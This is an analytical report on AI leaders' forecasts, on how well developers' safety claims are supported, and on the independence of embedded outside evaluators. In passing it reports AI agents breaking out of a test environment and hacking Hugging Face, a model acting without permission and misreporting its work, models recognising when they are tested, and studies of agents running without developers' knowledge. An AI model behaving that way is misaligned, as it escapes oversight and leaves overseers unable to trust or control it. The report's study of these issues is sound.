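| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the target | Right, by its own measure |

Amodei's forecast failed for the industry but nearly came true at Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests that he started from Anthropic's own experience. Around the six-month deadline, *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code generated and 20% to 25% of code put into production. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Cherny helps sell the tool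 that writes the code, so his figure is weaker evidence than an outside count. On the twelve-month deadline, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), which had saved the prediction hoping to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly oversimplified.

Altman's forecast about agents, quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), does not specify how much companies' output should have changed. OpenAI's research intern had a firmer deadline, but OpenAI set and defined the target and measured the result itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A stricter judge could have called the target missed, because the same post reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful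 tasks of four to eight hours.

Four of the six scored forecasts were too early, and a wish to impress investors would bias forecasts in that direction. But the four amount to about two separate errors, because Amodei's two forecasts come from a single answer and Musk's two make almost the same claim.

The table probably also understates how often leaders are too cautious. A list of forecasts due by 2026 leaves out anything a company predicted for 2030 that happened in 2026. As jessicata points out, people who make notable predictions about the near future also tend to expect the most from it.

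Other ways of choosing forecasts give different scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" predictions, and one of the five it had settled was a hit. The State of AI Report, which an investor publishes, grades all of its own year-ahead forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Predictions usually get attention because they are bold, so the Ledger's figure is a poor guide to how often leaders are right in general.

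### Forecasters with no product to sell

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects covered and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
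|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

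Academic surveys did worse on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The median member of a panel of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A quarter of the panel gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

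A tally of hits and misses would not show how large these errors were. One forecaster in jessicata's collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That forecast was off by about eight months and counts as a miss. The date of the researchers' median forecast has not yet arrived.

Outsiders also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their forecasts of test scores were much more accurate. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7%, and were slightly too optimistic about a popular coding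 test.

Earlier forecasts by outsiders were not always too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions of 352 AI scientists, surveyed in 2016 about 32 milestones, to be "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as computing power.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were the slowest to anticipate AI progress over the past 18 months, that experts were also too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. This conclusion suits Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but the article also lists Todd's own misses, including a forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem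 by the end of 2027.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recommended treating chief executives' statements as weak evidence and relying on outsiders. The commenter cited surveys with median forecasts of 2081 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and 2116 for the automation of all human jobs. The second figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. Its median for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, although such machines should be able to do every job. Because the wording of the question changed the median by 69 years, the survey can't be used to correct executives' bias very precisely.

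On mathematics, a reader who followed the commenter's advice would have ended up with a large error instead of a small one. A financial interest is therefore a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, or even that a disinterested one is more accurate. The recent comparison does favor the leaders, however, because AI has advanced unusually fast since 2024, which makes habitual optimists look more accurate than they would in a slower period. Progress on driverless cars was slower, and Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, criticizes Musk for a decade of overoptimistic predictions about them.

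### Interest, belief or inside knowledge?

An AI company leader who makes an optimistic forecast may be trying to sell something, may sincerely believe it, or may have seen a model that the public has not. Marcus favours the first explanation for Musk, whose errors he describes as "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". But a sincere optimist would also err in that direction, which is why an enthusiastic analyst is hard to tell from a dishonest one. The three explanations do, however, lead to different predictions.

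| Evidence | Selling | Sincere belief | Inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private plans compared with public forecasts | Plans are more cautious | Both agree | Both agree |
| The same person after leaving and selling all shares | Becomes more cautious | Changes little | Becomes less accurate as the knowledge dates |
| Accuracy compared with outsiders | Worse | No better | Better, mainly on the next year or so |

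The most accessible evidence comes from former employees, and those from OpenAI disagree. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" after leaving, while Andrej Karpathy expects it to take about a decade. Miles Brundage, also formerly of OpenAI, predicted in 2025 that something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" would exist by the end of 2027. So leaving has not made everyone cautious, which counts a little against the idea that staff talk up AI only because they are paid to. But people who leave are not typical, and some may keep their shares or start businesses that depend on the same forecast coming true. A proper test would ask many employees the same questions every year, record their financial interests, and keep asking after they leave.

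A company's spending can also show what its leaders believe. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic doesn't buy more computing power if AGI is imminent. The limited purchases could mean that Amodei is less confident in private than in public. They could also be prudent, because he thinks his forecasts of AI progress have been right to within "a year or two", and a company that bought several years' worth of chips two years too soon could go bankrupt. Researchers would need the internal revenue forecasts behind the orders to tell which explanation is right.

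The timing of forecasts is easier to study. Fortune noted that Musk made another bold prediction in June 2026, just after the initial public offering of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Around the start of September, in a remark quoted by Marcus, Altman said that superintelligence might now arrive soon, which he had not expected a year earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after the remark circulated. Altman may have been advertising the model or honestly reporting his view after seeing it, and one remark isn't enough to tell which. If leaders' forecasts regularly became bolder before launches and share sales and more cautious afterwards, advertising would be the better explanation.

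Inside knowledge can mislead forecasters as well as help them. Amodei apparently knew how fast Anthropic's programmers were adopting AI, but he wrongly expected everyone else to keep up. Staff at an AI company have the newest models, are unusually enthusiastic, and work with people who can fix the tools, so their rate of adoption is a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

### Forecasts still open

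Several forecasts can't be scored yet:

- Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in "late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research knows of no other AI company with an official date.
- Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most of the work of software engineers.
- Musk said in August 2026 that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.
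- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2025 that there was a 50% chance of AGI within three years, according to jessicata.
- OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- Hassabis puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*.

Readers can already check whether a forecast's date keeps moving later. Musk's date was 20 months away in April 2024 and still 16 months away in August 2026. Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. The 50% figure for 2030 is consistent with that range, though a steady forecast may still be wrong.

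Anthropic's forecast has the earliest deadline of those about AGI, and people will probably argue over its definition of powerful AI. The AI must match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and be able to "interface with the physical world". One reader of jessicata's collection took this to mean doing what a laureate could do in days or weeks, which is much easier than making a discovery worth a Nobel Prize.

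## How well supported are developers' claims about safety?

Outsiders have to judge a developer's claim that an AI model is safe to release mainly by the evidence and reasoning the developer publishes. In 2025, developers left out much of that reasoning. They explain more now, but they have also begun to announce that some models are too dangerous for general release, and critics suspect that these announcements are advertising.

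### From a test result to a release

A developer usually needs five steps to get from a test to the claim that a model is safe to release. The developer's commercial interests can affect each step.

| Step | What the developer decides | How an interest can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Which harm to consider, and who might cause it | Leaving out a harm that would be awkward to test |
| Test | Which tasks stand in for that harm | Choosing tasks that reveal little about it |
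| Elicitation | How hard to try to draw out the ability | Stopping early because a low score is welcome |
| Threshold | What result would count as dangerous | Keeping it vague, or moving it after seeing the result |
| Judgement | Whether the evidence as a whole permits release | Letting executives overrule the safety staff |

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they have reason to elicit a model's best performance. They have less reason to do so on a test of a dangerous ability, where a high score may mean costly safeguards or a delayed launch.

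The number of attempts a tester allows can by itself greatly change the reported success rate. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, a tester who allows one attempt will report 10%, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The 65% figure is more relevant if a criminal could see which attempt had worked, and the 10% figure is more relevant if one failure would end the plan.

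Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed models one attempt on tests of whether they could do AI research. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 using one attempt, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. By contrast, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported the model's highest capability scores at any effort setting.

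Outside testers sometimes got much higher scores from a model than its developer did. On one set of AI research tasks, a Claude model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did, though Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Other researchers raised a Meta model's success rate on one set of hacking tests from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thinks the Meta model was not dangerous, in which case Meta reached a true conclusion from bad evidence. Stein-Perlman also calls these examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the errors can be but not how common they are.

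### A biology test with an unexplained conclusion

OpenAI's 2025 safety claims about its o3 model show how the steps in a safety argument can fail to support one another. The threat was that the model might help novices create known biological weapons. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 scored so high that OpenAI said the test was nearing the limit of what it could measure. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts.

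OpenAI's threshold was whether a model could "meaningfully help" novices. It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so but had not reached that threshold. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never explained how its models' scores supported that conclusion, or what result would have changed it.

OpenAI's claim of safety may still have been right, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work better than an expert and yet be unable to guide a beginner through it. But the four tests could not support that claim, because an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only when the model scores low on it. A controlled trial comparing beginners with and without the model's help would have been more useful.

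The other developers' reporting had similar gaps. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic had said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did too well on one biology test for the test to rule out danger, but left this out when it reported on the Claude 4 models.

### What has improved since 2025

OpenAI no longer argues that its best models lack dangerous hacking skills. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model reached "Critical", a level at which it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards. The argument for safety now depends on those safeguards, which the developer is again judging itself, rather than on a low test score. It therefore matters less if testing fails to bring out the model's full abilities.

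The reasoning is also easier to follow. Anthropic's August risk report sets out numbered claims that a critic can dispute one at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which alignment tests the company built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test simply by having trained on similar material. OpenAI also warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The company made these clarifications six days after first publishing the card.

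When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, it similarly admitted that no set of evaluations reliably catches every way a model can fail, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Thresholds seem to have improved least. An expert panel that reviewed the evidence in June 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Anthropic with strong elicitation. The index still recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It gave OpenAI similar advice, and also recommended removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the company's internal safety group.

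Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. A company that can revise its rules when a model gets close to a threshold isn't tightly bound by them, though rules written before anyone had seen such a model may well need revision. Fortune (2025) pointed to another OpenAI clause, under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably argue that holding back achieves less once the danger is on the market, but it would also lose the most sales by holding back after a rival's launch.

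### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers twice a year. For the summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

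| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | D | F |
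| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The grades depend mostly on what companies disclose, and the institute says it had to assume their official reports were truthful. The index can therefore show that an argument is missing, but not that a test result is false. The four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey also ranked lowest, so their lower grades may partly reflect the missing answers rather than worse practices.

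The institute chose panel members without conflicts of interest, but several are prominent advocates of regulation or have warned publicly about extreme risks. Their views may be sincere but unrepresentative. Some indicators also have little to do with whether a company's claims are true. One is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

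*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and supports each score with a quotation. Such an assessment can establish what a company has promised, but not whether the company has kept its promises.

### Were the promises kept?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments on safety, security and public trust that they signed in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

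The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without describing how. This is quite likely for security promises, because publishing details could help an attacker. The scores may also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues accepted what companies wrote about themselves. The study is therefore a better measure of how much of the companies' conduct outsiders can see than of how many promises the companies kept.

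Pledges to pause are easier to assess because anyone can compare the old wording with the new. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind now support a pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

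The companies reasonably argue that a pause by one careful developer might only help careless ones. But they could have made the same argument when they gave the pledges. A promise to stop at some distant level of ability requires no sacrifice from a company until one of its models gets close to that level.

### Is danger a selling point?

Critics have also accused developers of exaggerating danger to make their models look powerful. The dispute has centred on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in the first half of 2026 but released only to selected partners because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

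*Against Credulous AI Hype* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how commentators repeated Anthropic's results. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had told listeners that Anthropic's Mythos model could turn a flaw in Firefox into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for its previous model. According to the essay, Anthropic had tested a simulated Firefox without some critical defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

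The drop shows that the 72% is weak evidence of how Mythos would perform against an up-to-date browser, but not that there was no improvement. If the earlier model's 1% came from the easier version of the test, as Wiblin's comparison implies, Mythos did better on the hard version than its predecessor did on the easy one. The essay's figures come from Anthropic's report, so Anthropic had disclosed the limitation that its admirers left out.

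The essay suggests that Anthropic may have published claims about Mythos without releasing the model to build excitement before its share sale, and that Mythos may not have been ready. The suspicion is reasonable because outsiders can't easily check claims about a model they can't use. One commenter believed that Anthropic had published cryptographic commitments to its unreleased findings. These would partly address the problem by letting anyone confirm later that the company had the findings when it said it did.

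The essay also cites an "independent analysis" in which small, freely available models found many of the same flaws. A commenter pointed out that the analysis came from AISLE, a company that sells a system for finding software flaws. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the software around a model matters more than the model. Its researchers also gave the small models selected pieces of code to check, which is much easier than searching a whole program, and did not report how often the models raised false alarms.

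Later evidence seems to support Anthropic's warning about Mythos more strongly for exploiting security flaws than for finding them. AISLE had found five officially listed flaws in the widely used program curl before Mythos scanned it and found one. Mythos may have had fewer left to find, but curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. AISLE's founder, who disclosed that role, later reported that AISLE had found six more flaws that Mythos missed. However, the security company Cloudflare found that other models spotted many of the same bugs as Mythos but, unlike Mythos, failed to combine them into a working attack.

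### Replies to the charge of advertising

Telling business customers that a product may be extremely dangerous is an unusual way to sell it, as one of the essay's critics argued. Governments may also respond to such warnings by restricting the product. The US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, suspended within days of its public release in June. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request and released it to the public on 9 July.

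Lost sales don't prove that a warning was sincere, because a company may not expect the restrictions, or may gain more from investors than it loses from customers. An announcement can also combine a boast with a warning. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes OpenAI celebrating the arrival of AGI while labelling the model a critical cybersecurity risk.

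People and organisations without a model to sell have given similar warnings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which protects US government communications, urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards. The agency was reacting to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, so its warning was not fully independent, but it has the expertise to judge those disclosures. Such warnings support the general claim that AI has become dangerous in cybersecurity, but they don't confirm a particular figure such as 72%.

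### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its commitment to safety than its announcements. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to a September wire report by Seetharaman. It had also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August, perhaps the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed development because of a model's hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

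On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

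The fault was closely related to a quality that customers want. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and Reece presumes that OpenAI timed it to lower expectations. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day. Both events could explain why OpenAI talked to reporters when it did, but neither is a good reason to cancel a product. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, so customers had an alternative.

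Holding back the upgrade probably had a modest cost. OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion, so if the upgrade would have raised sales by 5%, each month's delay cost about $210 million. That is less than 0.02% of the company's reported value, and a small gain in trust could have made up for it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back the upgrade, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product.

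Even so, the decision is hard to explain as an attempt to promote the model by calling it dangerous. Announcing that a model misleads its users does not make it look impressive in the way that announcing it hacks too well would. Stein-Perlman had doubted in 2025 that test results would often affect release decisions, though they did in this case.

### Which way does each claim lean?

The direction of the incentive depends on the claim, and a developer can have reasons both to understate and to overstate the same ability.

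| Safety claim | Likely direction of bias | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Ability understated | Outside testers who get more out of the model |
| The model is dangerously capable | Ability overstated, especially before a launch or share sale | Government restrictions, and later tests by users |
| The safeguards work | Protection overstated | Incidents that become public |
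| The model follows instructions and reports honestly | Reliability overstated | Customers who see it misbehave |
| The company will pause if necessary | Strong promises early, weaker ones later | Comparison of old and new wording |

A developer's claim deserves more weight when it goes against the developer's likely bias. Anthropic, for example, raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though the new rating could still be too favourable.

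Claims about safeguards call for the most caution. Developers gain almost nothing by understating how well their safeguards work. They now admit that their best models have dangerous abilities, so the case for releasing those models depends mainly on the safeguards.

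## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI models, and how could they be paid?

Outside evaluators could check whether a developer's safeguards work as well as it claims, but for now the developer chooses the evaluators and decides what they see. METR, the best known evaluator, takes no money from AI companies. It still needs their permission to do its most valuable work, which gives them influence over it that no rule about fees would remove.

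### Evaluators move into the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators could often test a model only when it was nearly finished, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from deeper access, but the point is hard to dispute, because an agent that breaks out during development does its damage before any release test begins.

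In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic started with METR in October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Under Anthropic's terms, its other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

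In its funding statement, METR lists donations from foundations and individuals and names the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens" that the companies provide. These tokens are a real subsidy, since a test that generated a billion output tokens would cost $40,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2.

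Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, which is closer to the way bond issuers pay for ratings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

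An average of $200 million a year is small next to Accenture's yearly revenue of around $70 billion. That should help Accenture stay independent, because in one model of rating agencies, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from other sources. But Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and a report that frightened those customers could cost it more than losing Anthropic's business.

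### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four participating groups. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

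Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than leaving them with the managers under review. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about any model used only internally, and outsiders know least about those models.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask to redact confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to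 confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might one day be bought by the company it evaluates is in much the same position as the analysts who covered banks that might hire them, even if it has already refused an offer.

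| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays | METR's donors, with free tokens from developers | Anthropic | Not OpenAI, except for computing and workspace |
| Access | Like an employee's | Less than METR's | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions | Tighter than METR's | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

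Critics say that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

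### Public money and investors' money

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers pay for it. It can risk annoying a developer more easily than a small non-profit can, but it began by testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which a developer can decline to renew. It also helps to fund METR, so agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence.

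Leaderboard companies such as LMArena raise money from investors, who want the business to grow. Growth depends partly on developers, who enter their models and sometimes buy private testing. However, a leaderboard can rank a released model without its developer's permission, so it has more freedom than an evaluator who needs access to unreleased models. Outsiders can also test a public ranking, as Singh and colleagues did when they entered the same model on LMArena twice.

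### How access can act like a fee

Suppose an evaluator values another year of access to a company at $10 million, because access brings better research, new staff and more donations. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that access by ten percentage points, publishing it costs the evaluator $1 million on average. The company could create the same incentive by offering a $1 million bonus for a mild report, but people would notice the bonus.

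Losing access can also hurt an evaluator more than losing a fee. An accounting firm with a hundred similar clients loses 1% of its business when one leaves. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and only Anthropic can give an evaluator access to its unreleased ones. METR's donors presumably want candid reports, though, so a reputation for leniency would also cost it money.

The Transluce pilot creates this incentive from the start. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with deeper access for early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the next assessment.

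METR has been unusually frank about how its need for good relations with AI companies affects its work. In early 2026 it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR writes in a note to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that this need affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

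One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This fairly describes the bargaining position, but leaving out a weak claim is normal editorial caution. It becomes bias only if weak claims that flatter the company are treated more leniently. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure was a more serious concession, because readers would never have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after seeing bad results.

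### What METR published anyway

METR has also published conclusions unfavorable to a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and judged its conclusion inadequately supported. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so in this case the evaluator kept its role after criticizing the company.

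Another example is Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic as less sure in a private version of the same report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure, but a reader of the public version could easily have assumed that the speed-up was well below two.

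METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

Anthropic's reason is good, since faster rivals could intensify a race that worries safety researchers. But the public got a conclusion without most of the evidence for it, much as a bond investor gets a rating. Readers have to rely more on an evaluator's independence when it can publish less of its evidence.

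In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough to be a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside if they applied to it, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away.

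Gyges also suspects an attempt to evade oversight. That goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic could have found a more lenient reviewer than one that had just criticized its risk report. The social ties and the revocable access are still weaknesses.

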